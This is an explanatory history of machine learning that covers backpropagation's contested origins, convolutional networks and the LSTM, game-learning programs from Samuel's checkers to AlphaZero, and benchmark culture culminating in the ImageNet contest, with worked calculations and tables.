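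Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed training layered networks by backpropagation around 1971. He recalls Minsky objecting that everybody knew neurons send only 1s and 0s. Werbos's committee first doubted that the method would work and later, by his account, found it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. His 1974 thesis instead used the method to forecast nationalism, and his paper on using it for neural networks came out in 1982.

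That year David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, arrived at the method independently while trying to extend Widrow and Hoff's rule to hidden layers. Geoffrey Hinton told him that the method would get stuck in local minima, settings that no small change improves although better ones exist elsewhere. Hinton then spent more than a year on a rival design, the Boltzmann machine. When that stalled, he asked the students in the group to program backpropagation. They all refused, so he did it himself in a weekend. His test network had to pass eight signals through three hidden units. The hidden units did not form the binary codes he expected, and he nearly gave up before noticing that the error was zero. In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper in *Nature* showing that hidden units trained this way develop useful features of their own.

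*Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) also names Bert Speelpenning, who automated the method in 1980, and David Parker, who reinvented it in 1985. Werbos told Olazaran that the idea had probably spread by word of mouth, but Rumelhart firmly denied having heard of Werbos before publishing.

Jürgen Schmidhuber is the most persistent critic of the usual story. His *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) credits Linnainmaa with the method and Werbos with applying it to networks. It describes the 1986 paper as an experimental study of a known technique and says the paper failed to cite earlier work. Hinton agrees at least that he did not invent the method, and Synced (2020) quotes him as calling press reports that he did "completely wrong".

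Schmidhuber is right about the dates, but an early date is little evidence of influence. *backstory of backpropagation* finds almost no citations of Linnainmaa's thesis before the 2010s, whereas after 1986 nobody needed to invent the method again. Schmidhuber's stronger objection is to the claim that nobody could train hidden layers before the 1980s. In 1965 Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Soviet Ukraine, published a method that built networks one layer at a time, fitting each new layer by regression and then removing units that did not help on separate data. By 1971 Ivakhnenko had a network of eight layers. Minsky and Papert did not cite the Soviet work. In Japan, Shun'ichi Amari proposed in 1967 to train all layers together by gradient descent, and Amari's student Saito got a small network to separate groups that no single threshold unit could.

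### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network learns a small set of weights, called a filter, and applies it everywhere in a picture, whereas a fully connected network has to learn separately what an edge looks like at each place. For example, the filter (−1, 1) subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, so sliding it along the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 gives 0, 1, 0, −1. The 1 marks the left edge of the bright patch and the −1 its right edge, wherever the patch lies.

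Connecting every pixel of a 28 × 28 picture to every cell of a 26 × 26 map takes 529,984 weights, while a 3 × 3 filter produces a map of the same size with only nine. Downsampling then shrinks the map, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small block, so that a slight shift of the object makes little difference. Later layers apply new filters to the shrunken maps.

Kunihiko Fukushima introduced this alternation of filtering and downsampling in 1979 in the Neocognitron, a network that did not use backpropagation. Schmidhuber credits Alex Waibel with combining shared filters and backpropagation in 1987, for speech. Yann LeCun's group did the same for images from 1989. Backpropagation only has to be adjusted to add up a shared weight's rates over all the positions where the filter uses it. The first big application was reading handwriting. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote in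 their 2015 review that one such system was reading more than 10% of American cheques by the late 1990s.

### The LSTM

Speech and text are sequences, and a recurrent network handles them by feeding its own output back in at the next step. In "the keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb is "are" because "keys", five words earlier, is plural, so the network has to retain that information through the steps in between.

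Training such a network requires running backpropagation backward through time, which multiplies the rates by another factor at each step. If the factor is typically 0.5, a signal shrinks to about a millionth of its size after 20 steps, and the network learns almost nothing from inputs that far back. If the factor is well above 1, the signal explodes.

Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published a remedy in 1997, the long short-term memory or LSTM. It gives each unit a memory cell that changes mostly by addition:

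new cell value = f × old cell value + i × candidate value

The numbers f and i are gates. The network computes each from the current input and its own previous output, using learned weights and a sigmoid that keeps the result between 0 and 1. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the cell keeps its content, such as the fact that the subject was plural. A third gate controls how much of the cell's content affects the output. During backpropagation, the error signal along the cell is multiplied only by f at each step, so with f at 0.99 about 82% of it is left after 20 steps. The 1997 design had no f and carried the old value over in full. Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added f in 1999 so that a cell could also clear itself.

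By 2016 Google was using LSTMs for voice recognition and translation. The transformer, which makes better use of large amounts of computing power, soon replaced them in most work on language.

### From idea to effect

The gap between publication and large practical effect was usually long:

| Idea | In print | Large practical effect | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADALINE rule | 1960 | Signal filtering, mid-1960s | about 5 |
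| Backpropagation | 1970 | Image recognition, 2012 | 42 |
| Convolutional layers | 1979 | Image recognition, 2012 | 33 |
| LSTM | 1997 | Voice recognition and translation, 2015–16 | about 18 |

These figures depend on judgement. Someone who counts backpropagation from the 1986 paper and accepts cheque reading as a large effect gets about twelve years instead of 42.

Slow computers are a good explanation for the delay in the years after 1986. In 2010 Schmidhuber's group set a new record on the MNIST digits with plain backpropagation in a deep network. The method was 40 years old and the digits had been public for twelve years, but the hardware had changed. The group trained the network on graphics chips, which also made it practical to use large numbers of distorted copies of the digits. A year later the group's convolutional network beat human performance in a traffic-sign contest. Schmidhuber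 estimates that a dollar bought about a million times less computing in the early 1990s than in 2022.

This explanation is much weaker for the years before 1986. Minsky told Olazaran that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow, because backpropagation typically takes 100,000 repetitions. Papert thought anybody could have run the 1986 experiments in the 1960s without much funding. A rough calculation supports Papert's view for the smallest experiment, the exclusive-or network, which has seven adjustable numbers. At six operations per number per case, 100,000 passes through its four cases take 6 × 7 × 4 × 100,000, or about 17 million operations. An IBM 7094 of 1962, at very roughly 100,000 operations a second, would have needed around three minutes.

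Researchers in those years mostly lacked the belief that it was worth trying. Widrow said that the group "would have given our eye teeth" for such a method, yet its members never gave up on-or-off units. People who knew the calculation from control theory or numerical analysis were not trying to train networks. Low interest probably mattered after 1986 as well. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes Hinton describing the environment as "fairly hostile until quite recently", and Schmidhuber notes that before 2010 many researchers thought plain backpropagation could not train deep networks. But that opinion rested partly on experiments with slow machines, so it isn't fully separate from slow hardware as a cause.

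It is harder to tell from these examples whether scarce data held networks back. The 2010 record needed no new collection of pictures, but the 2012 result depended on one as well as on faster chips. Scarce data may have limited what networks could recognise more than whether they could learn.

The last three lags in the table get shorter mainly because they began at different times but all ended within a few years of each other, so they don't show that ideas now reach practice faster. The similar end dates suggest a shared cause, such as cheaper computing. ADALINE fits this explanation, since a single unit needed so little computing that it was useful almost at once. The table also leaves out every idea that never had a large effect, including the Boltzmann machine, which Hinton still preferred to backpropagation in 1995.

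## Programs that learn by playing games, from checkers to Go

Backpropagation needs a correct output for every training example, which a program learning a game rarely has. The program makes dozens of moves before it wins or loses, and the result doesn't show which moves were responsible. Reinforcement learning deals with such problems. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, often much later, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future.

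### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel worked on checkers in his spare time at IBM. The program looked at least three moves ahead and rated the resulting positions with a "scoring polynomial", which was mostly a weighted sum:

score = w₀ × piece advantage + w₁ × mobility + w₂ × control of the centre + …

It then worked backwards from these scores, assuming that it would pick the highest on its own turns and its opponent would pick the lowest.

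In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) tested two ways of learning. In one, rote learning, the program stored each position it encountered with the score from its look-ahead. If that position turned up at the end of a later three-move look-ahead, the stored score already reflected three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played openings well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had barely improved.

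The other method changed the weights. Two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. After each move, Alpha compared its earlier score for the position with the score it got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so Alpha gave more weight to the terms that had counted in its favour. Alpha used 16 terms at a time from a list of 38 that Samuel supplied, and replaced those that seemed useless. If Alpha won, Beta copied its weights.

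Alpha compared two scores that came from the same formula, so a formula that just counted the squares on the board would always have produced matching scores and been useless. To prevent this, Samuel fixed the weight on piece advantage by hand. After 28 games, observers called the program's play better than average, although it still couldn't win with two kings against one in a corner.

Arthur Samuel's checkers program soon had a reputation that exceeded its skill. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the best players in the country. In an account reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the team behind the later checkers program Chinook, writes that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966 and lost the 1962 game by moving the last piece that guarded his back row. Nealey won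 the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966, Samuel's program lost all eight of its games against the two players in the world championship match.

Magazines were still calling computers unbeatable at checkers in the 1970s, and in 1992 a Canadian funding official asked Schaeffer whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier. Chinook won the man-machine world championship in 1994, and in 2007 the University of Alberta announced that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. A timeline based on the 1962 headlines therefore dates championship-level checkers 32 years too early.

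### Matchboxes and temporal differences

*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) described a machine that learned noughts and crosses without a computer. It had 287 matchboxes, one for each position that the opening player could face, and each contained beads whose colours stood for moves. Donald Michie shook the box for the current position and played the move of whichever bead rolled to the front. After a loss, he removed the bead played from each box used in the game. After a draw, he added one bead of the colour played to each of those boxes, and after a win he added three.

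The first box held four beads for each of three opening moves, so each move had a 33% chance of being chosen. One draw raised the chance of the move played to 5/13, or 38%, and one loss cut it to 3/11, or 27%. Boxes for late moves held only one bead of each colour, so a single loss could rule out a move for good. This reflected a guess that later moves usually contribute more to a loss.

Backgammon has more than 10²⁰ positions, too many to give each its own box. Waiting for the final result before learning is also wasteful. If a player reaches a position that usually wins but then loses through bad dice, learning only from the result would mark down the good moves that led there.

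Temporal-difference learning instead adjusts each prediction towards the next one. In 1988, Richard Sutton, in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, set out the general method and named Samuel's program as a forerunner. Its simplest rule is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated value of the current position, V(s′) is the estimated value of the next position, and r is the reward for the step. The size of the correction depends on α, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. In a game where only winning counts, r can be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and γ can be 1, so V estimates the probability of winning.

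Suppose the program gives one position a value of 0.5 and the next a value of 0.7, and the learning rate α is 0.1. The move between them brings no reward, so the first position's new value is 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52. If the next move wins the game, the second position's value rises to 0.7 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0.7) = 0.73. The next time the program goes from the first position to the second, it will adjust the first towards 0.73. Over many games, information about wins and losses spreads back from the end of the game towards the opening.

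### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM combined this rule with a neural network and first reported the results in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992). The network took in 198 numbers describing a backgammon position and estimated the chance of each outcome. With 40 hidden units, it had about 8,000 weights. On each turn, the program tried the 20 or so legal ways to play its dice roll and chose the one that led to the best-rated position. It played both sides, and backpropagation used the difference between successive estimates to adjust the weights.

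The weights started at random, so early games could drag on for thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, reports that the network picked up basic tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces, within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games (some accounts say 300,000), it matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games and had won a computer championship in 1989. This version knew only the rules and the raw board. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and the resulting versions played world-class opponents:

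| Version | Self-play games | Result against top players | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 300,000 | lost by 13 points in 51 games | −0.25 |
| 2.0 | 800,000 | lost by 7 points in 38 games | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 1,500,000 | lost by 1 point in 40 games | −0.03 |

The later versions of TD-Gammon had more practice, but they also looked a move further ahead. A few dozen games are also a small sample when dice affect the results. Better evidence comes from rollouts, in which a computer plays out the game thousands of times after each candidate move, with different dice rolls. Rollouts suggested that for an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, TD-Gammon's move was better than the one experts had favoured for 30 years, and tournament players adopted it.

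Attempts to repeat this success in chess, Go and checkers did much less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Tesauro had already suggested that the dice might explain why. Dice force a program to visit varied positions even if it always plays the move it rates highest. They also help random games end, and they make the chance of winning change smoothly from one position to the next, whereas in chess moving one pawn can turn a win into a loss.

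Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is on many lists of machine learning milestones, though it won mainly by search and owed little to learning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the design it shared with other strong chess programs. Grandmasters helped to choose the features for scoring positions, programmers tuned the weights, and a very fast search used the scores to choose moves. The search saved time by abandoning a move as soon as it found a reply that made the move worse than an alternative.

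### DeepMind's Atari player

TD-Gammon could try out each legal move because it had the rules. The program that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) received only the screen, the score, the list of joystick actions and a signal when the game ended. Earlier networks for games such as Pac-Man had relied on hand-made inputs like the distance to the nearest ghost, according to *From Chess and Atari to StarCraft and Beyond* (2020).

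A program that can't predict the next screen needs a value for each action, not just for each position. A convolutional network took in the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 grey pixels, and produced one value, Q, for every possible action. Training moved the value of the action taken towards

r + γ × (highest Q on the next screen)

Q-learning is the temporal-difference rule with actions added. It tends to be unstable in a large network, because successive frames are nearly identical and the program's current play determines which frames it trains on next. If it favours moving left, it soon has almost no data about moving right. Mnih and colleagues therefore stored the last million frames of play and trained on random samples from them. The program also chose moves at random, all of them at first and later 10%.

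The program used the same design and settings to learn seven games, training separately for each. It beat earlier learning programs on six and a human expert on three. In 2015, DeepMind published an improved version that reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. It scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to complete a long sequence of correct actions before earning any points. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

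### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Go has roughly 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody had found a good formula for scoring its positions. AlphaGo used two neural networks instead. DeepMind trained the policy network on about 30 million positions from human games until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, then improved it through self-play. The value network learned to predict the winner from positions in self-play games.

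A tree search combined the two. It repeatedly followed a line of moves from the current position, choosing at each point the move with the highest total of

average value so far + c × policy probability × √(visits to the position) ÷ (1 + visits to the move)

Suppose c = 1 and a position has 100 visits. Move A has 80 of them, an average value of 0.55 and a policy probability of 0.6, so its total is 0.55 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.62. Move B has 20 visits, an average value of 0.50 and a policy probability of 0.3, so its total is 0.50 + 0.3 × 10/21 = 0.64. The search tries B next, even though A has the higher average value so far. At the end of each line, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game. After the search, it played the move with the most visits.

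AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, sooner than many experts had forecast. Five games give little information about the size of its advantage, since a player evenly matched with Lee would have a 19% chance (6/32) of winning at least four of them. Stronger evidence came the following winter, when an improved version won 60 online games against professionals.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped the human games, the quick simulated games and the separate networks. One network produced both the move probabilities p and the value v, starting from random weights. After each self-play game, training reduced

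loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the game's result and π is each move's share of the search's visits. The first part improves the prediction of the winner. The second trains the network to anticipate what the search will choose, and because the next search starts from a better network, it produces better targets in turn. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

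Later that year, AlphaZero dropped the parts of AlphaGo Zero that were specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had used rotated and reflected copies of each position, which is valid in Go but not in chess, and had assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. AlphaZero did neither, and used almost the same settings for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver and colleagues report that it passed the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. Generating the games took 5,000 specialised chips, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72, examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Critics thought the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, but in a fuller test of 1,000 games that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6.

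| Program | What it removed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon, first version | Samuel's list of features | Rules, coding of the board |
| Atari player | Rules, coding of the game's state | Screen, score, list of actions |
| AlphaGo | Hand-written scoring formula | Rules, human games, some Go features |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games, Go features | Rules, symmetries of the board |
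| AlphaZero | Symmetries, tuning for each game | Rules |

Game-playing programs came to rely less on human knowledge, but the decline was uneven. The first version of TD-Gammon learned without expert features or human games. Tesauro added expert features to later versions, and AlphaGo still started from human games 24 years after the first TD-Gammon. Learning from self-play alone was therefore an old idea by 2017. It worked in Go because of larger networks, far more computing power and the newer idea of using search to produce the training targets, so better hardware explains only part of the progress.

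### Games as yardsticks

Samuel chose checkers because it has definite rules and a definite goal, no known method guaranteed a win or a draw, and enough people knew the game to judge the program's play. Computers can also simulate games quickly, so a program can practise millions of times. The public understands comparisons with human champions.

Many games also have ratings. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score, counting a draw as half a win, of

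1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the Elo scale, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 76%, and one with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 91%. Unlike a percentage score, which stops at 100, Elo has no fixed maximum, so it can track progress well beyond the level of the human champion. But it measures strength only relative to other players, and in top-level chess, frequent draws narrow the rating gaps between players.

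A rating also doesn't measure ability at other tasks. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each game, and the weights that played chess could not play Go. The methods transferred better, as long as researchers could build a simulator and score the results. Tesauro's group reused TD-Gammon's method to decide how much IBM's Watson should bet on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which Watson won in 2011. In simulations, learned betting raised its win rate from 61% to 67%. Watson played so differently from people that self-play was unsuitable, and the group first had to model human contestants using records of nearly 300,000 clues.

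Tesauro warned in 1995 that a backgammon program can generate unlimited experience, but a trading program has only the market's actual history to learn from. In 2022, DeepMind avoided this problem in one area of mathematics by turning the search for faster matrix multiplication into a game. For some matrix sizes, its program AlphaTensor found methods that needed fewer multiplications than any known before. Developers of language models have since applied reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer.

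## Shared data sets and the image-recognition result of 2012

Unlike games, reading handwriting and naming the object in a photograph have no built-in scoring rule, which is partly why Munson had warned against comparing scores from different laboratories. Learning was then a minority interest in artificial intelligence. The field's best-known products in the 1980s were expert systems, whose rules came from interviews with specialists. By 2012 learning from examples had become central to the field, and public data sets let anyone track its progress numerically.

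### Neighbours, trees and votes

In 1967, Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a limit on the error rate of the nearest-neighbour method, which copies the label of the single most similar example. With two classes and unlimited examples, the error rate is at most 2e(1 − e), where e is the lowest error rate any method could reach. If e is 10%, nearest neighbour gets at most 18% of cases wrong. Its drawback is that the program has to search its stored examples every time it answers.

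A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one measurement. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients with stomach pain have appendicitis. A common measure of how mixed a group is uses the formula 2p(1 − p), where p is the share with appendicitis. For all 100 patients, it equals 0.5. Splitting them by whether the pain is in the lower right might produce one group of 50 with 40 cases and another with 10, and the measure for each is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. Splitting them by nausea might produce groups with 27 and 23 cases, which are almost as mixed as before. The program therefore puts the question about pain first, then looks for the best next question within each group.

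The statistician Leo Breiman helped develop decision trees in the 1970s while working on pollution forecasts for Los Angeles and on identifying ships for intelligence agencies. Jones (2018) explains in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)* that trees were appealing because they could take hundreds of measurements one at a time, whereas the usual methods first reduced them to a few and permanently lost information.

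Single trees are unstable, because changing a few examples can change the first question and everything below it. Breiman's random forest of 2001 trains hundreds of trees, each on a random sample of the examples and with a random choice of measurements available at each question, and takes a vote. If classifiers are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three classifiers and 98% of the time with 25. The real gain is smaller because trees trained on the same data share many mistakes, which the randomness is meant to reduce.

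Boosting, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire made practical in 1995, trains simple classifiers one after another. If the first gets two of ten examples wrong, the method raises the weight of those two until they count for half the total, so the next classifier has to do better on them. In the final vote, a classifier with weighted error rate e gets a weight of ½ ln((1 − e)/e), which is 0.69 for an error rate of 20% and 0.20 for 40%.

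### Support-vector machines

Suppose a graph has white dots at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and black dots at (3, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 3). The vertical line x = 1.5 separates the colours but passes within half a unit of a dot on each side. The slanting line x + y = 3 also separates them and stays at least 1.41 units from every dot. A support-vector machine uses the separating line with the widest empty band around it, because a new dot that differs slightly from the old ones is then less likely to fall on the wrong side.

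In *Machine learning*, the text of a 1996 lecture, Gammerman (2025) compares the line to a magnetic rod whose field spreads until it touches the nearest dots, which hold the rod in place. The four dots that touch the band in the drawing are the support vectors. Removing the other two, (0, 0) and (3, 3), would not change the line.

To find the line, the method makes w₁² + w₂² as small as possible while keeping

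w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 1 for every black dot, and ≤ −1 for every white dot

The band is 2/√(w₁² + w₂²) wide, so smaller weights give a wider band. For the six dots, w₁ = w₂ = ½ and b = −1.5, which gives a width of 2.83. This problem has no local minima worse than the best solution, which is an advantage over neural networks. Gammerman adds that support vectors usually make up only 3–5% of the training examples, and that their expected share is an upper limit on the probability of error.

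Real groups often overlap, so the usual version allows some dots inside the band at a penalty. It can also draw curved boundaries by adding measurements. For example, a single threshold unit can't compute exclusive-or from x₁ and x₂ alone, but it can with the product x₁x₂ as a third input, because x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ gives the correct output in all four cases. A formula called a kernel has the effect of adding a great many such products without calculating each one. Vladimir Vapnik worked on related ideas at a control-science institute in Moscow in the 1960s and 1970s, and he developed the full method with Isabelle Guyon and others at Bell Labs in the 1990s.

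### Public data and hidden tests

By then researchers had a better way to compare such methods. Everyone trains on the same public examples, a referee scores their programs on unseen examples, and the scores form a ranking. Narayanan (2024), in *Pre-read*, traces this approach to a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA in response to a credibility crisis in language technology. Bill Highleyman had already outlined much of the idea in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and sent his data to other researchers by post.

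In 1998, Yann LeCun's team reported error rates on the MNIST test digits of 12% for a plain linear classifier, 5% for nearest neighbour, 1.1% for a support-vector machine and 0.95% for a convolutional network. With 10,000 test digits, the convolutional network made only 15 fewer errors than the support-vector machine. The scores gave little reason to prefer neural networks, which were harder to train.

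The Netflix Prize turned such comparisons into a public contest. In 2006, the film-rental company offered a million dollars for predicting customers' ratings 10% more accurately than its own program. It released about 100 million ratings and withheld others for scoring. Half of the withheld ratings determined the public ranking and the other half determined the prize, so a team could not win just by tuning its program to the ranking. The best entry was 8.4% better than Netflix's program after one year and 9.4% better after two. In 2009, a merged team won with a 10.06% improvement by blending hundreds of predictors. Netflix engineers later wrote that the company never used the full winning blend because the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work.

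### Values or performance?

Jones argues that researchers doing this kind of work came to judge models mainly by how well they predicted, even if nobody could interpret them and they revealed nothing about causes. In 2001, Breiman contrasted this approach with academic statistics, which starts by assuming a model of how the data arose. Jones traces the attitude to postwar engineers on military contracts, who had to find tanks in aerial photographs and did not need a theory of vision. It spread in the 1990s, when companies had collected more records than they could analyse. Combined predictors were accurate, though Breiman admitted they were "almost inscrutable". Jones thinks their acceptance made the later return of neural networks possible.

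Mendon-Plasek goes further and argues that much of AI turned into machine learning in the late 1980s and early 1990s because researchers' values changed, not because machine learning performed better. They came to think that learning from large, messy data sets was a better way to understand the world than logical description. Mendon-Plasek also disputes that neural networks suddenly proved superior around the turn of the century, because much of the field's framework was in place by the early 1960s.

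This is hard to test, because few people ran expert systems and learning programs on the same cases. There is some evidence against it. Neurogammon beat conventional programs to win its 1989 backgammon title. Gammerman describes a program that learned from the records of 6,387 Scottish patients with abdominal pain. Using Bayes' rule and assuming that symptoms were independent, it diagnosed 74% of new patients correctly, compared with 76% for consultants and 61% for junior doctors. This doesn't show that hand-written rules would have done worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests that another cause was loss of faith in the older approaches, which made room for new ones.

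Some of the best evidence that performance mattered less than its champions claimed comes from Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*. David Hand picked ten data sets at random and compared Fisher's linear discriminant of 1936 with the best result in the literature. The baseline was to give every case the most common label. These are four of the ten:

| Data set | Baseline error | Linear discriminant | Best method | Share of the gain from the linear method |
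|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segments | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Votes in Congress | 38.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% | 95% |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% |

The share was at least 85% on all ten. Hand argued that differences as small as the remaining ones often disappear in practice. For example, a bank trains its program on past borrowers but uses it on future ones, who may differ. Class definitions can also be arbitrary, the costs of different mistakes may be unknown, and researchers tend to get the best results from the method they know best.

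Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that hype about new methods does not rule out important progress, and that the easiest gains naturally come first. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected more examples of complex models failing in practice. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points Raised*, added evidence for simple rules, but also described a way to compare classifiers when it is not known how serious each kind of mistake is. Another difficulty is that, in Hand's own table, the linear method made almost six times as many mistakes on the image segments as the best method, which matters if each mistake has serious consequences. Hand, in *Rejoinder*, accepted that the ratio of error rates might be a sensible measure for reading postal codes, where the data change little over time.

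These results weaken the idea that newer algorithms explain the rise of machine learning, but they compare learning methods only with each other. Mendon-Plasek's claim is plausible for the years around 1990, when comparisons with other kinds of AI were scarce. It is less plausible for 2012, when a single contest result changed what most competitors did within a year. The result could have this effect only because competitors had already agreed to judge methods by their test scores, so the change in values helps explain why performance came to matter so much.

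### The ImageNet contest

The 2012 contest used photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories. Its makers gathered candidate pictures with search engines and paid online workers to check them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest, which began in 2010 and covered 1,000 categories with about 1.2 million training pictures. An earlier contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and about 20,000 pictures.

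Each picture had one correct label, although many showed several objects. Entrants could therefore submit five guesses per picture, and the top-5 error rate was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. Random guessing gives 99.5%, which one unlucky entry in 2014 matched exactly. The winners, using only the training pictures provided, did much better:

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall in points | Fall in proportion |
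|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.6% | 3.1 | 47% |

The first two winners used hand-designed features to describe small patches of each picture, then classified the results with support-vector machines. Every later winner was a convolutional network. The winning error rate fell by the most percentage points in 2012, but it fell by a larger proportion in 2014 and 2015. The claim that AlexNet's error was "almost half" the runner-up's applies only to a version trained on extra pictures, which had an error rate of 15.3% against the runner-up's 26.2%.

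Chance can't explain the gap between AlexNet and the runner-up in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated 99.9% confidence intervals of 16.0–16.8% for AlexNet's error rate and 25.7–26.7% for the runner-up's. Comparisons with earlier years are less exact because the organisers replaced some categories in 2011 and 2012. Three contests are also too few to establish whether 2012 broke with a longer trend.

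By Hand's measure, the 2011 winner achieved 77% of the improvement over guessing that ResNet made in 2015, but it made seven times as many mistakes as ResNet. The older methods would therefore have been poorly suited to sorting photographs without human supervision.

### How AlexNet worked

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with about 650,000 units and 60 million parameters. Its input was the colour values of a 224 × 224 pixel patch of each picture. It had five convolutional layers, the first with 96 filters that each covered 11 × 11 pixels. Three fully connected layers followed, and the last gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The convolutional layers held only about 4% of the parameters but did most of the arithmetic, because they applied each filter all over the picture.

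Training took about 90 passes through the pictures and lasted five to six days on two graphics processors made for video games. Each processor had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the team put half of the units on each and let the halves exchange results only at certain layers. The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per picture puts the training computation at about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, but counting the repeated use of each filter raises the estimate to roughly 5 × 10¹⁷. Later networks needed far less computation to match AlexNet's accuracy.

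Most of the ingredients already existed:

| Ingredient | Earlier history | Effect in AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution with backpropagation | Late 1980s | Removing any middle layer cost about 2 points of first-guess accuracy |
| Units that turn negative totals into zero | In use by 2010 | Training about six times faster in a small test |
| Graphics processors | Convolutional networks by 2011 | Using two allowed a bigger network and cut the error by 1.2 points |
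| Shifted, mirrored and recoloured pictures | Distorted digits in the 1990s | Much less memorising of the training pictures |
| Dropout | New in 2012 | Less memorising, but about twice as many training steps |
| Averaging five networks | Ensembles of the 1990s | Error down from 18.2% to 16.4% |

Rectified linear units, which turn negative totals into zero, mattered because they have a slope of 1 whenever they are active, while the slope of a sigmoid is never more than ¼. Ignoring the effect of the weights, five sigmoid layers can shrink the error signal by a factor of 1,024 as it passes back through them. Dropout switched off each unit in two of the fully connected layers with a probability of one half each time the network trained on a picture, so no unit could depend on particular others being active.

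The main new idea was dropout, which came from the same Toronto laboratory. Otherwise, the achievement was making known methods work together at a much larger scale. A single network would still have beaten the runner-up by about 8 points, so the win did not depend on averaging several networks' predictions.

### After 2012

The 2013 contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and most of them used deep convolutional networks. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) attributes the speed of modern machine learning to shared data, shared code and open competition. The adoption of AlexNet fits this explanation well, since Krizhevsky published the code and rivals could start from the winning design instead of reconstructing it.

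The contest also helps to separate the causes of progress. The classification data stayed the same from 2012, so the fall in error from 16.4% to 3.6% among entries restricted to those data must have come from better designs and more computing, not more labelled pictures. The number of layers of weights grew from eight in AlexNet to 152 in ResNet. In a related contest for finding and locating objects, Russakovsky and colleagues measured the effects of data and method separately for one team. More training data raised the score of the team's unchanged program from 22.6% to 26.3%, and a better method raised it to 32.0% on the same larger data set.

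ResNet's error was also below the roughly 5% usually given as human performance. That figure comes mainly from one trained person, who mislabelled 5.1% of 1,500 pictures. A second person got 12% wrong on a smaller sample. Many of the categories were dog breeds, which most people never learn to tell apart, so the comparison is weak evidence about human vision in general. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) records a winning error of 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers ended the classification contest.

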